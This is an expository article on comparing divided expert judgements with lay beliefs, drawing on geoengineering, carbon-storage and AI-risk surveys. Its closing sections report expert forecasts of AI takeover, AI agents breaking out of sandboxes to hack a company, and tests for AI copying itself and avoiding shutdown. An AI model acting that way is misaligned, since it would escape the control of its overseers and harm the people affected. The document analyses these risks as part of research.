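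### Seven for laboratory research, four for field trials

Rothman and colleagues sorted the ten experts they interviewed into three groups. Four supported both laboratory research and small field trials, three supported only laboratory research, and three opposed both.

The team then increased each kind of research in each map and looked at how the overall risk to society changed. In all ten maps, more laboratory research lowered the risk if the expert supported it and raised the risk if the expert opposed it. The same was true of field trials.

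The ten matches out of ten are only weak evidence that the maps capture why the experts think as they do, because the interviewers had pointed out mismatches and let participants change their maps. Ten matches from the first drafts would have been impressive, since chance alone would produce them about once in 1,000 tries. For field trials, the team says that the maps matched "after suitable modifications", but it doesn't report how many matched before. Some participants may have corrected a slip in the questionnaire, and others may have adjusted an arrow until it led to the conclusion they already held. Publishing the first and final versions of each map would help readers tell the difference.

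Some interviewees also held views that were more conditional than a vote for or against. Two opponents of laboratory research would accept a moderate amount but feared that large investments would distract from more urgent climate science. A few opponents of field trials thought the trials were necessary for understanding the technique but wanted international governance and funding first. One supporter replied that nobody has clearly defined "democratic and inclusive" governance, and that waiting for it would mean never using a technique that might turn out to be safe.

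The experts agreed more about a third scenario, deployment without any prior research. Most people on both sides thought it would teach the world something about the technique but raise the overall risk, and only one expected the overall risk to fall. A lay person who thinks untested deployment would be dangerous therefore agrees with nearly the whole panel, whatever its members think about research.

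Experts tended to support laboratory research more strongly if they doubted that cutting emissions and removing carbon dioxide would be enough to keep warming below 1.5 or 2 °C. Some experts who shared this doubt still opposed the research.

The May 2023 working paper describes itself as work in progress, with a more complete version in preparation for peer review. It prints one participant's map as an example, without the numerical strengths. The summary results show that the experts reached different conclusions, but not which arrows led to the differences. A reference model would need to include those arrows.

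### Similar estimates, different goals

Experts may also agree about causes and effects and still want different things. Dai, Burns and colleagues (2021), in *Elicitation of US and Chinese expert judgments show consistent views*, interviewed 13 American and 13 Chinese climate experts face to face. The two groups gave similar answers to most of the numerical questions, although earlier writers had stressed how China might differ from Western democracies on solar geoengineering. The American and Chinese experts differed over what climate they would like to see and which international body should regulate the technique.

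Groups of 13 can reveal only large differences. If three experts in one group and eight in the other had said yes to a question, the gap would not have been significant at the usual 5 per cent level. The finding is therefore stronger evidence against a deep split over the science than for real agreement. The differences found were largely about values, which a causal map does not show. Two experts with identical maps could want different temperatures. Printing only the maps would make them look unanimous, so the outcomes experts prefer and whom they want to make the decisions need a separate list.

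*Expert judgements on solar geoengineering research priorities and challenges* (Irvine, Burns and colleagues, 2024), a larger survey, found a similar pattern. Its 72 specialists included 18 of the 27 living authors with at least ten publications on the subject. Three-quarters of them gave stratospheric aerosols the highest priority of any technique, and experienced and less experienced researchers made nearly identical forecasts of the forcing in 2075. But when asked to design their own climate policy, 22 of the 38 who answered included solar geoengineering and 16 did not.

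Six of the 15 most published authors included solar geoengineering in their policy, compared with 16 of the 23 others. One interpretation is that people who know the technique best are the most aware of its risks. Irvine and colleagues prefer another, that researchers differ more in their values and political judgements than in their views of the science. The gap may also be due to chance, which would produce one at least this large about one time in ten. The contrast with climate experts in general is much stronger, because only four of the 26 whom Dai and colleagues interviewed included solar geoengineering.

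Some of what looks like a difference in values may come from different unstated forecasts. When participants in the larger survey met to discuss the results, some said they expected demands for deployment soon, others not for decades, and others never. Those who expected an early decision wanted research on the practicalities, while those who expected a late one wanted a better general understanding. A map without dates would not show this, so an interviewer would have to ask about timing.

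The survey also shows how recruitment can exclude one side of an argument. Irvine and colleagues invited people who were working on solar geoengineering or related climate science, and none of those surveyed wanted zero spending on it. A reference model based on that panel would contain disagreement about how to do the research but hardly any about whether to do it.

### The case for not choosing among the experts

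The policy researcher Janne Hukkinen had found this kind of disagreement in more ordinary environmental disputes. *Institutions in Environmental Management* (Hukkinen, 1999) includes cases on water quality in Colorado, salty and toxic irrigation water in California, and waste management in Finland. Each expert had their own mental model of the problem and what to do about it. The models were always inconsistent with one another, and many were also internally inconsistent.

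Hukkinen gives two reasons against picking one diagram as the correct account. There was no basis for ranking the others below it, and choosing one would have polarised people further in an already heated dispute. The analyst should instead study how the experts' thinking differs and where individual experts contradict themselves.

The first reason is convincing when experts disagree about questions that nobody has been able to test, but it doesn't justify keeping a diagram that the evidence has refuted. For example, if an expert on radon drew an arrow from uranium mines to every contaminated basement, printing that diagram beside the standard one would mislead readers about what is known. Keeping models side by side still requires somebody to decide which views are responsible, just as a panel does.

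The advice about contradictions conflicts with the method used for the ten geoengineering maps, in which interviewers helped each expert to remove them. Removing contradictions makes the maps easier to compute and compare, but a contradiction may be a sign of a reason that the map cannot represent. For example, an expert whose arrows imply that field trials are beneficial may still oppose them because they believe people have no right to alter the climate deliberately.

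Too little disagreement can also be a problem. In the Finnish case, policy makers knew they ought to think about the distant future, but the negotiations between organised interests gave them no incentive to do so, and long-term ecological questions hardly came up. A researcher who interviewed them could have drawn a single diagram that they all agreed on but that lacked an important part.

### Small samples and a shared vocabulary

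Individual maps take a lot of work, so there are usually few of them. If one expert in ten holds a certain view, a random sample of ten has about a 35 per cent chance of missing it, and it takes a sample of 29 to bring that chance below 5 per cent. Rothman and colleagues sought out both sides, which helps, but they caution against treating their ten participants as representative. *Who opposes solar geoengineering*, a web article on recent research, lists eight recurring rationales for opposition, and three opponents of laboratory research could hardly cover them all.

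Larger studies tend not to map each expert's views separately. Enevoldsen, Baum and colleagues (2022), in *Examining the synergies and tradeoffs of net-zero climate protection*, interviewed 125 experts about how solar geoengineering and greenhouse gas removal might help or hinder the United Nations' development goals, and counted how many mentioned each benefit or harm. For greenhouse gas removal, 116 mentioned a benefit and 93 a harm, so at least 84 mentioned both. We can tell from these counts which arrows belong in a diagram, but not whether an individual expert thinks the benefits outweigh the harms. Only 12 of the 125 experts came from the Global South, whose perspective Uriona Maldonado, Vaz and colleagues (2026), in *A system dynamics framework for untangling solar radiation modification perceptions*, describe as under-represented in the debate.

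To compare maps, the researcher needs the experts to use the same terms, but the definitions may favour one side. The definitions given to the ten experts describe small field trials as having a "trivial environmental impact", which an opponent may dispute. They also define the constituency for deployment as people and institutions that will promote it "irrespective of efficacy or need", which a supporter may find insulting. An expert who rejects a definition can still rate the arrow, but the rating may not mean the same thing as the other experts' ratings.

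The choice of outcome matters even more. Rothman and colleagues assumed that people support research because they expect a net benefit to society and oppose it because they expect a net loss. That leaves out anyone who thinks deliberate interference with the climate is wrong whatever its results. It also leaves out one of their own participants, who compared restricting laboratory research to restricting free speech. The definition of harm to society includes both the total harm and how it is distributed, so two experts who disagree only about how much inequality matters could rate an arrow differently.

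A common list of concepts also limits how different the diagrams can be. With 22 concepts there are 462 possible arrows, and the questionnaire asked about 46 of them. Participants could add others, but people who are given a list tend to work within it. Özesmi instead started with a blank sheet and an open question, and drew a personal map of the delta beforehand to avoid imposing it on anyone. The villagers' maps contained significantly more factors than those of the officials and conservation groups, and many of these factors concerned farming and livestock. A questionnaire based on the officials' concepts would have missed much of what the villagers knew. The drawback of starting with a blank sheet is that somebody later has to decide whether two people's different words mean the same thing.

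### How many diagrams to keep

None of these researchers offers a rule for how many diagrams are enough. With 46 arrows on each map, ten maps contain 460 judgements, more than most readers will compare. Grouping the experts by their conclusions reduces the ten maps to three, but it puts an opponent who fears a distraction from climate science in the same group as one who fears a lobby for deployment. Grouping by reasons would separate those two, but it could produce many diagrams, since there are eight rationales for opposition alone.

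The number of diagrams should depend on what they are for. Experts A and B above both think research lowers the risk by 0.10, and their arrows have the same signs. For a survey that covers only whether research is likely to do more good than harm, one diagram can represent both experts. A survey about what would make research safer needs a diagram for each, because A expects research to lead almost inevitably to deployment, while B thinks the danger lies in deployment itself.

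## Comparing lay beliefs with a divided reference model

Suppose a researcher has drawn separate diagrams for three experts on solar geoengineering and wants to compare them with public beliefs about small outdoor trials. One interviewee says: "They'd learn something from a small test. But once they've tested it, somebody will use it, and then people will stop bothering about emissions. And if there's a drought next door that year, the neighbours will blame the test."

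The three invented experts all agree with only one of her four claims:

- Expert A thinks a trial would improve understanding and lead to larger emissions cuts, because it would show how serious climate change is.
- Expert B thinks it would improve understanding, make deployment more likely and lead to smaller emissions cuts.
- Expert C thinks it would improve understanding and make deployment more likely, and has drawn no arrow to emissions.

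The researcher can score a layperson's beliefs against the points that all three experts share, against every point that at least one of them holds, or against each expert's diagram separately.

| Her claim | Shared points only | Anything any expert holds | Expert A | Expert B | Expert C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientists would learn something | correct | correct | correct | correct | correct |
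| Somebody would then use the technique | not scored | correct | not in diagram | correct | correct |
| People would bother less about emissions | not scored | correct | mistaken | correct | not in diagram |
| Neighbours would blame the test for a drought | not scored | new code | not in diagram | not in diagram | not in diagram |

### What each coding rule gets wrong

A researcher who scores only the shared points will never mark the layperson down for agreeing with an expert. But this rule ignores three of her four claims. Experts dispute two of these and never raised the third, and the results don't show that difference. The shared part also shrinks as the panel grows. If each expert independently has a 90 per cent chance of drawing a certain arrow, three experts will all draw it 73 per cent of the time, but ten will do so only 35 per cent of the time. If the researcher instead counts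 everything outside the shared part as wrong, even Expert B will be scored as holding two mistaken beliefs.

Scoring against every belief that any expert holds is too lenient. Another interviewee could say that a trial would lead to larger emissions cuts and get the same mark, because Expert A thinks so. The combined list is also a poor test of what people have missed. Two of its four entries are opposite effects on emissions, so nobody could get full marks without contradicting themselves. Expert B holds three of the entries and the other two experts hold two each, so all three would seem to have gaps in their knowledge.

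Scoring the interviewee against each expert separately gives the researcher the most information. The interviewee agrees with everything in B's diagram and everything in C's, but with only half of A's. However, this method produces no single mark, and a researcher could make the public look wise or foolish by choosing which expert to emphasise. Some people will also match an expert by luck. If ten experts give ten different sets of answers to five disputed true-false statements, someone who guesses has a 3 per cent chance of matching a particular expert on all five, but a 31 per cent chance of matching one of the ten.

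Researchers often avoid these problems by merging the experts first. *Differences in perceived sources of uncertainty in natural hazards science advice* (2024) compares maps drawn by 11 scientists, 10 people with some scientific training and 10 lay people in New Zealand. The researchers combined each group's maps into one picture and found that scientists focused on formal models of risk, while lay people focused on control and safety. This shows how the groups differed, but readers can't tell whether a lay person's map resembled any one scientist's.

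The three rules work best for different jobs. Coders need a list of every claim that any expert holds, or they will fail to record disputed claims. The researcher can then call a lay belief mistaken only if it contradicts something all the experts accept. For everything else, the researcher can report how many experts are on each side. Bruine de Bruin and Bostrom advise merging concepts that coders find hard to tell apart, which makes the coding more reliable but can hide a dispute. Three of the ten real geoengineering experts supported laboratory research and opposed field trials, so a single code for "research" would misrepresent them.

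### A belief that no expert holds

The interviewee's remark about the drought is in none of the diagrams. She said that the neighbours would blame the test for the drought, which is a claim about politics. If she had said that the test would cause the drought, all three experts could have corrected her, because so small a trial can't change the weather. But as atmospheric scientists, they may never have considered whom the neighbours would blame, even though a specialist in international relations might find it obvious. The researcher should therefore put the claim to each expert and may also need to bring in such a specialist, as with the poultry dip in Kenya.

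Experts can also leave out something important because nobody has studied it. Bruine de Bruin and Bostrom describe how infectious disease specialists recommended hand washing and face masks during the bird-flu scare of 2005, without evidence of how well people would follow the advice. A lay person who doubted that anyone would keep a mask on all day would have pointed to a gap in the experts' model.

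Experts sometimes account for a factor without showing it. When researchers at Carnegie Mellon wrote about carbon capture and storage (CCS) for people in Pennsylvania, lay readers asked how long each kind of power plant would last (Bruine de Bruin, Mayer and Morgan, 2015, *Developing communications about CCS*). The experts had already included lifespan in their cost figures, but readers could not see that.

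### The carbon-storage materials

Earlier interviews had shown that people knew little about carbon storage, associated it with nuclear waste and wanted to compare it with alternatives such as wind and solar power. Fleishman, Bruine de Bruin and Morgan (2010) therefore prepared materials on ten ways to generate or save electricity, and on seven combinations of them, for *Informed public preferences for electricity portfolios with CCS and other low-carbon technologies*.

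Their working paper, *Public Preferences of Electricity Portfolios with CCS and Other Low-Carbon Technologies*, describes how the team prepared its materials. Each technology had a sheet with the same headings, including cost, pollution, safety and lifespan. Specialists checked the facts. Eleven people without technical backgrounds then read the materials aloud and said whatever came to mind. After every few sessions, the team revised the text and specialists checked it again. The team also wrote 15 true-false questions about the points these readers had most often misunderstood. At the later workshops, the organisers went over every question that anyone in the group had got wrong.

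Sixty people from community groups in Pittsburgh ranked the options, assuming that Congress had ordered cuts in emissions from new power plants. They put energy efficiency first, followed by nuclear power, an advanced type of coal plant with CCS, and wind. Their favourite combination included all four. Participants in the working paper's slightly smaller sample were only slightly favourable to CCS when they rated it by itself, which the team calls reluctant acceptance.

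The team showed uncertainty about costs in a simple graph with a range around each best estimate. But the seven combinations also depended on a judgement about how much wind and solar power the grid could use, which some experts might dispute. The working paper kept wind below 7 per cent and solar panels below 1 per cent of the state's expected capacity in 2030, so participants could not choose a combination with more. The choice could therefore favour one side even if every sheet was accurate. If experts disagree about such a limit, researchers could prepare a set of combinations for each view and see whether the public's ranking changes.

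Balanced materials also can't guarantee a balanced reading. Bruine de Bruin and colleagues report an experiment in which people first read a one-sided message for or against CCS. Those who had read the favourable message then interpreted the same balanced materials more positively. With side-by-side diagrams, the first might similarly affect how people read the second, so a researcher should at least vary the order.

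### How people explain expert disagreement

Some readers will take disagreement as a sign that the experts don't know their job. In *Public perceptions of expert disagreement*, Dieckmann, Johnson and colleagues (2015) had 342 Americans each rate seven of 56 forecasts on subjects such as crime, health and climate change. Participants rated how much the experts disagreed, how competent and how biased the experts were, and how complex and random the subject was. The team then looked at which of the other ratings predicted perceived disagreement across the forecasts.

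| Group of respondents | Best predictors of perceived disagreement (regression coefficient) | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| Lower cognitive ability | expert competence (−0.35) | 11% |
| Lower self-rated knowledge | expert competence (−0.41) | 20% |
| Higher self-rated knowledge | expert bias (0.37) | 25% |
| Higher cognitive ability | complexity (0.21), expert bias (0.20), randomness (0.18) | 46% |

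Only the group with higher cognitive ability connected disagreement with the difficulty of the subject, and they also connected it with bias. These are correlations, so people may not have inferred incompetence from disagreement, but may have thought that some fields have both weak experts and frequent disagreement. In an earlier American survey with a direct question about why experts disagree on industrial risks, 55 per cent of people chose all three causes offered: incompetence, self-interest and lack of scientific knowledge.

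### Reporting a range and reporting a conflict

*A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication* (Gustafson and Rice, 2020) covers 68 experiments with 38,947 participants. Each experiment compared a message that mentioned uncertainty with one that did not, and measured outcomes such as belief in the message, its credibility or people's willingness to follow its advice. Reports of disagreement among scientists never had a positive effect, and they accounted for most of the negative effects. Numerical ranges and probabilities had either positive effects or no effect.

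The contrast is striking, but the review sorts results by direction and doesn't estimate an average effect size. The experiments on conflict often covered different topics from those on ranges, which may explain some of the difference. Gustafson and Rice excluded studies of visual displays, so we can't infer from their findings how people would react to several diagrams side by side.

Large experiments support the finding that ranges do little harm. According to AI Impacts' *Paper Summary*, van der Bles and others tested 5,780 people in the UK, who saw a statistic alone, with a numerical range, or with a verbal statement that it was uncertain. A later study of COVID-19 statistics involved more than 10,000 people in 12 countries. Scimex's *Numbers speak louder than words when communicating uncertainty in statistics* reports that a range slightly reduced trust in the numbers but did not affect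 trust in their source. Vague wording, such as "the number could be higher or lower", reduced both.

The benefit of a range may disappear if scientists add that they can't quantify everything. *SciCommBites' Striking the Right Degree of Uncertainty for Communicating Global Warming Impacts* describes an experiment with six messages about sea-level rise. Readers accepted the message and trusted the scientists most when it gave a range with both a lower and an upper limit. Acceptance and trust fell when the message with that range also said that some uncertainty would always remain. Such a statement is often true where experts disagree about structure, because every expert's range may leave out a cause.

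People's existing beliefs also affect how they respond to statements of uncertainty, according to *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency*. Dries, McDowell and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments, with about 600 and 1,001 Americans. In the first, people read that a COVID-19 vaccine either was or was not linked to a form of facial paralysis, with or without a statement that the evidence was uncertain. Mentioning uncertainty reduced trust among people who already agreed with the evidence and raised it among people who did not. The second experiment, on extreme weather, showed the same pattern.

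Van der Bles and others found no such dependence on prior beliefs. Dries and colleagues suggest that the messages in that earlier work may not have been controversial enough. Their own messages also gave a reason for the uncertainty, so explaining uncertainty doesn't always prevent a loss of trust.

Despite these results, turning every conflict into a range can conceal two schools of thought, as it did with the carbon-storage panel. A researcher could more honestly write, "Seven of the ten geologists put the chance of a leak near 1 in 20 and three put it near 1 in 1,000, mainly because they disagree about old wells." None of these experiments tested a sentence like that, so a researcher would need to try it on readers first.

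### An average expert on AI

Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) compared the public's answers with the average answers of an expert panel in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, later published in the journal AI & Society as *Charting the AI perception gap* (2026). They surveyed 1,100 members of the German public and 119 academic AI researchers, 77 of them from Germany. Each person rated a random 15 of 71 short scenarios of what AI might do within ten years, from promoting innovation to destroying humanity. Participants judged how likely each scenario was, how risky it was for them personally, how useful it was, and how positive or negative it was overall. The team converted the answers to a scale from −100 to +100.

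| Rating | Expert average | Public average | Standard deviation of expert ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 25 | 13 | 67 |
| Personal risk | 19 | 35 | 63 |
| Benefit | 15 | −5 | 62 |
| Overall value | −4 | −20 | 61 |

The experts were more optimistic on average, as Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* also found in the United States. But each gap between the groups is at most a third of the standard deviation among the expert ratings. Some of that spread comes from differences between the scenarios. If the published figures describe individual ratings, as they appear to, the standard deviation is still about 55 for both likelihood and risk after removing the differences between the scenarios' averages. Experts who rated the same scenario therefore often gave very different answers.

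For example, experts rated the likelihood that humans can no longer control AI at −24 on average, and the public rated it at +18. If the expert ratings for this scenario were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 55, about a third of the experts also considered it more likely than not, so a layperson who thinks it likely would disagree with the expert average but not with all the experts.

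The average can hide an even sharper split. About 25 experts rated each scenario, and they gave the destruction of humanity an average likelihood of −76. They could all have answered close to −76, but the average would be the same if 22 had answered −100 and three, certain of catastrophe, had answered +100. With so few experts for each scenario, the averages also have a margin of error of roughly 22 points either way.

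Some gaps between the experts and the public are not disagreements, because the risk question asked about risk "for yourself personally". The experts gave an average risk rating of −13 to the scenario in which AI threatens their professional future, and the public gave it +15. A professor of computer science and a call-centre worker could both be right about their own jobs. When the two groups rate overall value differently, neither is making a factual error. Brauner and colleagues don't treat the experts as correct, and they warn against AI systems that suit experts' preferences better than the public's.

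The label "expert" also covers a wide range of knowledge. Eleven of the 119 said they had basic knowledge of AI and 51 called themselves well informed, so more than half did not describe themselves as experts or recognised authorities. The averages don't show whether the self-described experts and authorities answered differently from the rest.

Brauner and colleagues have published their data, so another researcher could replace each expert average with the full distribution of answers. That researcher still couldn't score the public separately against each expert, because everyone rated a random 15 of the 71 scenarios, and a member of the public and an expert have only about three in common. The ratings also lack arrows linking causes to effects, so two experts who gave the same answer about losing control of AI may have had entirely different causes in mind.

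## What experts on AI risk disagree about

The averages from the German survey could not show how far apart individual AI experts are, but two public statements from the autumn of 2026 give some idea. In November Paul Christiano opened a series of lectures in Toronto by saying that he sees a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He helped invent the training of chatbots on human feedback, later ran the US government's AI safety institute, and had just joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In his definition of a takeover, quoted in *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), AI systems pursuing goals would "call the shots" on Earth as people do now, and anyone who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. He said in a podcast interview, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), that the risk over the next year was closer to 10 per cent than to 1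 per cent. *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives his three-year figure as about one in two if the AI companies take no proactive steps.

Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for the neural-network research behind today's AI. He told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that he wasn't worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity.

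Such statements show the extremes of expert opinion but not where most experts fall between them. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) collects similar figures for the chance of an AI catastrophe, from zero (LeCun) through about 50 per cent (Christiano and the Turing laureate Geoffrey Hinton) to almost 100 per cent (the AI-safety writers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Roman Yampolskiy). It calls them guesstimates and makes no prediction from them.

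### What the panels were asked

The largest ongoing source of expert forecasts is LEAP, which the Forecasting Research Institute describes in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). The same people answer its questions roughly every month. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) includes answers from 63 computer scientists, 57 people in the AI industry, 60 economists and 97 researchers at policy think tanks, as well as 58 superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting contests) and 1,022 members of the public.

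The ninth wave, in May and June 2026, asked about catastrophe, which the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) defines as the death, within five years, of more than a tenth of the people alive at the start. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel, 2026) reports a three-round Delphi study from late 2025 in which 272 experts rated 24 risks. The Delphi study set a far lower threshold, and according to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, catastrophic harm could mean over a million deaths, over $100 billion in damage, or a harm to civilisation such as the collapse of privacy.

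| Who answered | Outcome | Period | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts (median) | AI catastrophe that kills over 10% of people | by 2030 | 0.3% |
| LEAP experts (median) | the same | by 2050 | 2% |
| LEAP experts (median) | AI-driven event that kills 50 people or costs $100 billion | by 2050 | 62% |
| Delphi experts (mean) | catastrophic harm, on the lower threshold | 2025 to 2030 | over 10% for 18 of the 24 risks |
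| Christiano | AI takeover | next 12 months | about 10% |

The first two figures come from Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). They concern a tenth of humanity, or over 800 million people, while the Delphi threshold was one million deaths or a sum of money, so they conflict with the Delphi results less than they seem to. LEAP's question about a smaller event is a fairer comparison. If such an event happens by 2050, the median expert thinks there is a one-in-four chance that it will happen by 2031. Multiplying the two medians gives 0.62 × 0.25, or about 16 per cent, which is close to what the Delphi experts gave for many single risks.

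The Delphi figures are also means, which a few very worried people can raise. They are hard to combine because the risks clearly overlap. If 18 independent risks each had a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe and the other six had a 5 per cent chance, the probability of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be about 89 per cent. But "competitive dynamics", one of the five risks that the experts considered most severe, is mainly a cause of others on the list, such as dangerous capabilities. A diagram could show these links as arrows, but 24 separate ratings leave them out.

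Small changes in a question's wording also affect experts' estimates. In 2023, AI Impacts asked AI researchers how likely future AI was to cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, and the median answer was 5 per cent. It asked others how likely this was to happen because people could not control advanced AI, and their median was 10 per cent. The second outcome is a special case of the first, so it can't be more probable. Mentioning a cause probably made the outcome easier to imagine.

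One LEAP question asked experts what share of the panel would later describe AI progress as slow, moderate or rapid. The Forecasting Research Institute first reported the answers as probabilities of the three scenarios, then revised the report after readers objected, according to the discussion under its *Introducing LEAP*. An expert who was certain that progress would be moderate, but expected a third of her colleagues to call it rapid, would have answered "a third" for rapid progress even though she gave it no chance.

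### How much of the disagreement is about numbers

LEAP asks each expert for a distribution, so its researchers can separate disagreement between experts from each expert's own uncertainty. A pooled curve combines the two. If the experts are weighted equally, its variance is the average of their own variances plus the variance of their means. Suppose one expert centres a date on 2040, another centres it on 2060, and each has a standard deviation of ten years. Their own uncertainty contributes 100 to the pooled variance, and the distance between their means contributes another 100. In LEAP's forecasts, too, about half the variation is between experts and half is within each expert's own distribution. About half the uncertainty would therefore remain if all the experts agreed on a central estimate.

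Experts' forecasts of catastrophe depend heavily on how fast they expect AI to improve. LEAP asked experts for the probability of a catastrophe under each of two scenarios. In the slow one, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks.

| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
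| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The gap between the estimates for 2100 resembles one that the institute found in its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. There, the median AI expert gave a catastrophe of this size a 12 per cent chance by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave it about 2 per cent. The resemblance may be a coincidence, but disagreement about the speed of progress would be enough to produce a gap of that size.

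Christiano and the median LEAP expert must disagree about what happens once superintelligence exists, as well as about how soon it will arrive. Christiano sees about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers don't slow down. If the median expert became certain of rapid progress, that expert's risk by 2030 would rise from 0.3 to 1 per cent, still far below the 10 per cent Christiano gives for a single year. Part of the remaining difference is due to definitions, since a takeover need not kill a tenth of humanity. But if only half of takeovers did, Christiano's figure would still be 5 per cent. If a takeover requires superintelligence, his two figures imply roughly a 30 per cent chance of takeover soon after superintelligence arrives.

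The LEAP experts answered before the autumn of 2026, and some may have changed their minds since. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, writes that Christiano pointed to the hundreds of mathematical results that AI systems had produced in about a month.

### A tool or an agent

Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts on their familiarity with AI safety ideas and their reactions to AI safety arguments. Their responses, reported in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), fell into two clusters. Some experts view AI as a tool that people can control, while others view it as an agent that people may be unable to control. These views disagree about the structure of the model. An expert in the first cluster would draw arrows from users, designers and regulators to the harm. An expert in the second would add a node for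 the system's own goals, with arrows to the actions it might take to pursue them.

Better sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain AI agents, would remove most of the danger on LeCun's diagram but only some of it on Christiano's. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. LeCun told Forlini that the agents in such incidents were doing "exactly what they've been asked to do", and blamed badly designed sandboxes. He considers such incidents entirely preventable. Christiano also thinks the companies' security is poor, but he expects them to lose control of their systems during very rapid progress even if they fix today's faults. According to Patel, Christiano thinks better grading of AI systems during training will help for the next few generations of models, but that no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence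 under control.

The reasons LEAP's experts gave also imply different diagrams. Some thought AI was becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that a catastrophe without it was hard to imagine. Others saw the main routes that don't involve AI as substantial risks. They also disagreed about whether smaller disasters would lead to protective rules before anything could kill a tenth of humanity. A diagram for those who expected this needs an arrow from early harm back to regulation.

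Field found that the experts who knew least about AI safety were the least concerned. Only 21 per cent of the 111 experts surveyed had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as staying switched on. Field concludes that unfamiliarity influences how people assess the risk. That may be true, but people who already worry about AI are also more likely to read about its dangers, and a single survey can't separate the two explanations. If unfamiliarity were the main cause, sceptics should become more concerned after studying the arguments for weeks.

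### Two months of argument

The Forecasting Research Institute had already tried this in April and May 2023. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* summarises its report, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The 22 participants were eleven specialists who were concerned about AI and eleven sceptics, of whom nine were superforecasters and two were specialists. Over eight weeks they read background material, made forecasts and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

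The concerned group and the sceptics forecast the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover. The concerned group's median was 20 per cent and the sceptics' was 0.12 per cent, and neither group moved substantially towards the other. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding alone does not explain the disagreement.

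The participants then looked for cruxes, questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would most change their estimates for 2100. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Learning the answer could be expected to close only about 5 per cent of the gap, or one percentage point out of roughly 20.

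A hypothetical example shows how a seemingly decisive question can have so little effect. A concerned forecaster thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the answer will be yes, and a sceptic thinks there is a 5 per cent chance. Each forecaster's current estimate must equal the average of the estimates they would hold after a yes and after a no, weighted by how likely they think each answer is.

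| | Concerned | Sceptic | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 20% | 0.12% | 19.9 points |
| If the answer is yes | 25% | 2% | 23 points |
| If the answer is no | 17.9% | 0.02% | 17.8 points |

If we average their two chances, which gives 17.5 per cent, the expected gap is 18.7 points, about one point less than now. A yes would widen the gap in percentage points, but it would also raise the sceptic's estimate seventeenfold and reduce the ratio between the two estimates from 167 to 12.5. "Five per cent of the gap" therefore understates how much some sceptics would learn from a demonstration.

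The groups also wanted different evidence. The concerned participants' best questions were mostly about research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. The sceptics' best questions were about lethal technologies and about AI systems actually seeking power. Most sceptics were unmoved by theoretical arguments but said real demonstrations would change their minds. Even real events may not persuade some sceptics, though. LeCun, who was not in the study, saw only poor engineering in the attack on Hugging Face.

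The participants disagreed much less about the distant future. The median sceptic gave a 90 per cent chance, and the median concerned participant 88 per cent, that AI would surpass people in nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. Over the next thousand years, the sceptics gave a 30 per cent chance, and the concerned 40 per cent, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being. But the median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic expected this in 2450.

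So the same panel looks deeply divided about extinction by 2100, but fairly united when the question covers a wider set of harms over a thousand years. The two groups still disagreed about causes, including how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

*Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025), which the team later published in *Risk Analysis*, presents the study as a test of the limits of adversarial collaboration. The study took place in spring 2023, so it can't show whether the systems of 2026 would have changed anyone's mind. The 20-point gap also doesn't measure how divided the field is, because the organisers chose people who disagreed.

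### Disagreements about what matters

The surveys reveal less about values, partly because their questions mix values with forecasts. In LEAP's eighth wave, in April and May 2026, 57.5 per cent of the experts expected AI to have a positive overall effect on the United States over 20 years, and 68.4 per cent expected it to make people worse at forming meaningful relationships. If the same experts answered both questions, at least a quarter of them expected both and thought the benefits outweighed this loss. Another expert could accept all their forecasts and still call the overall effect negative. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) also reports that only 42 per cent of the public expected a positive effect. The gap between the public and the experts could reflect different priorities as well as different expectations.

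LEAP's definition of catastrophe counts only deaths. Christiano considers a takeover terrible even if nobody dies, so he would see disaster in a world where people lived comfortably under the control of AI systems, which LEAP's definition would exclude. The Delphi study's definition allows for intangible harms, but its experts had to decide how much lost privacy equals a million deaths.

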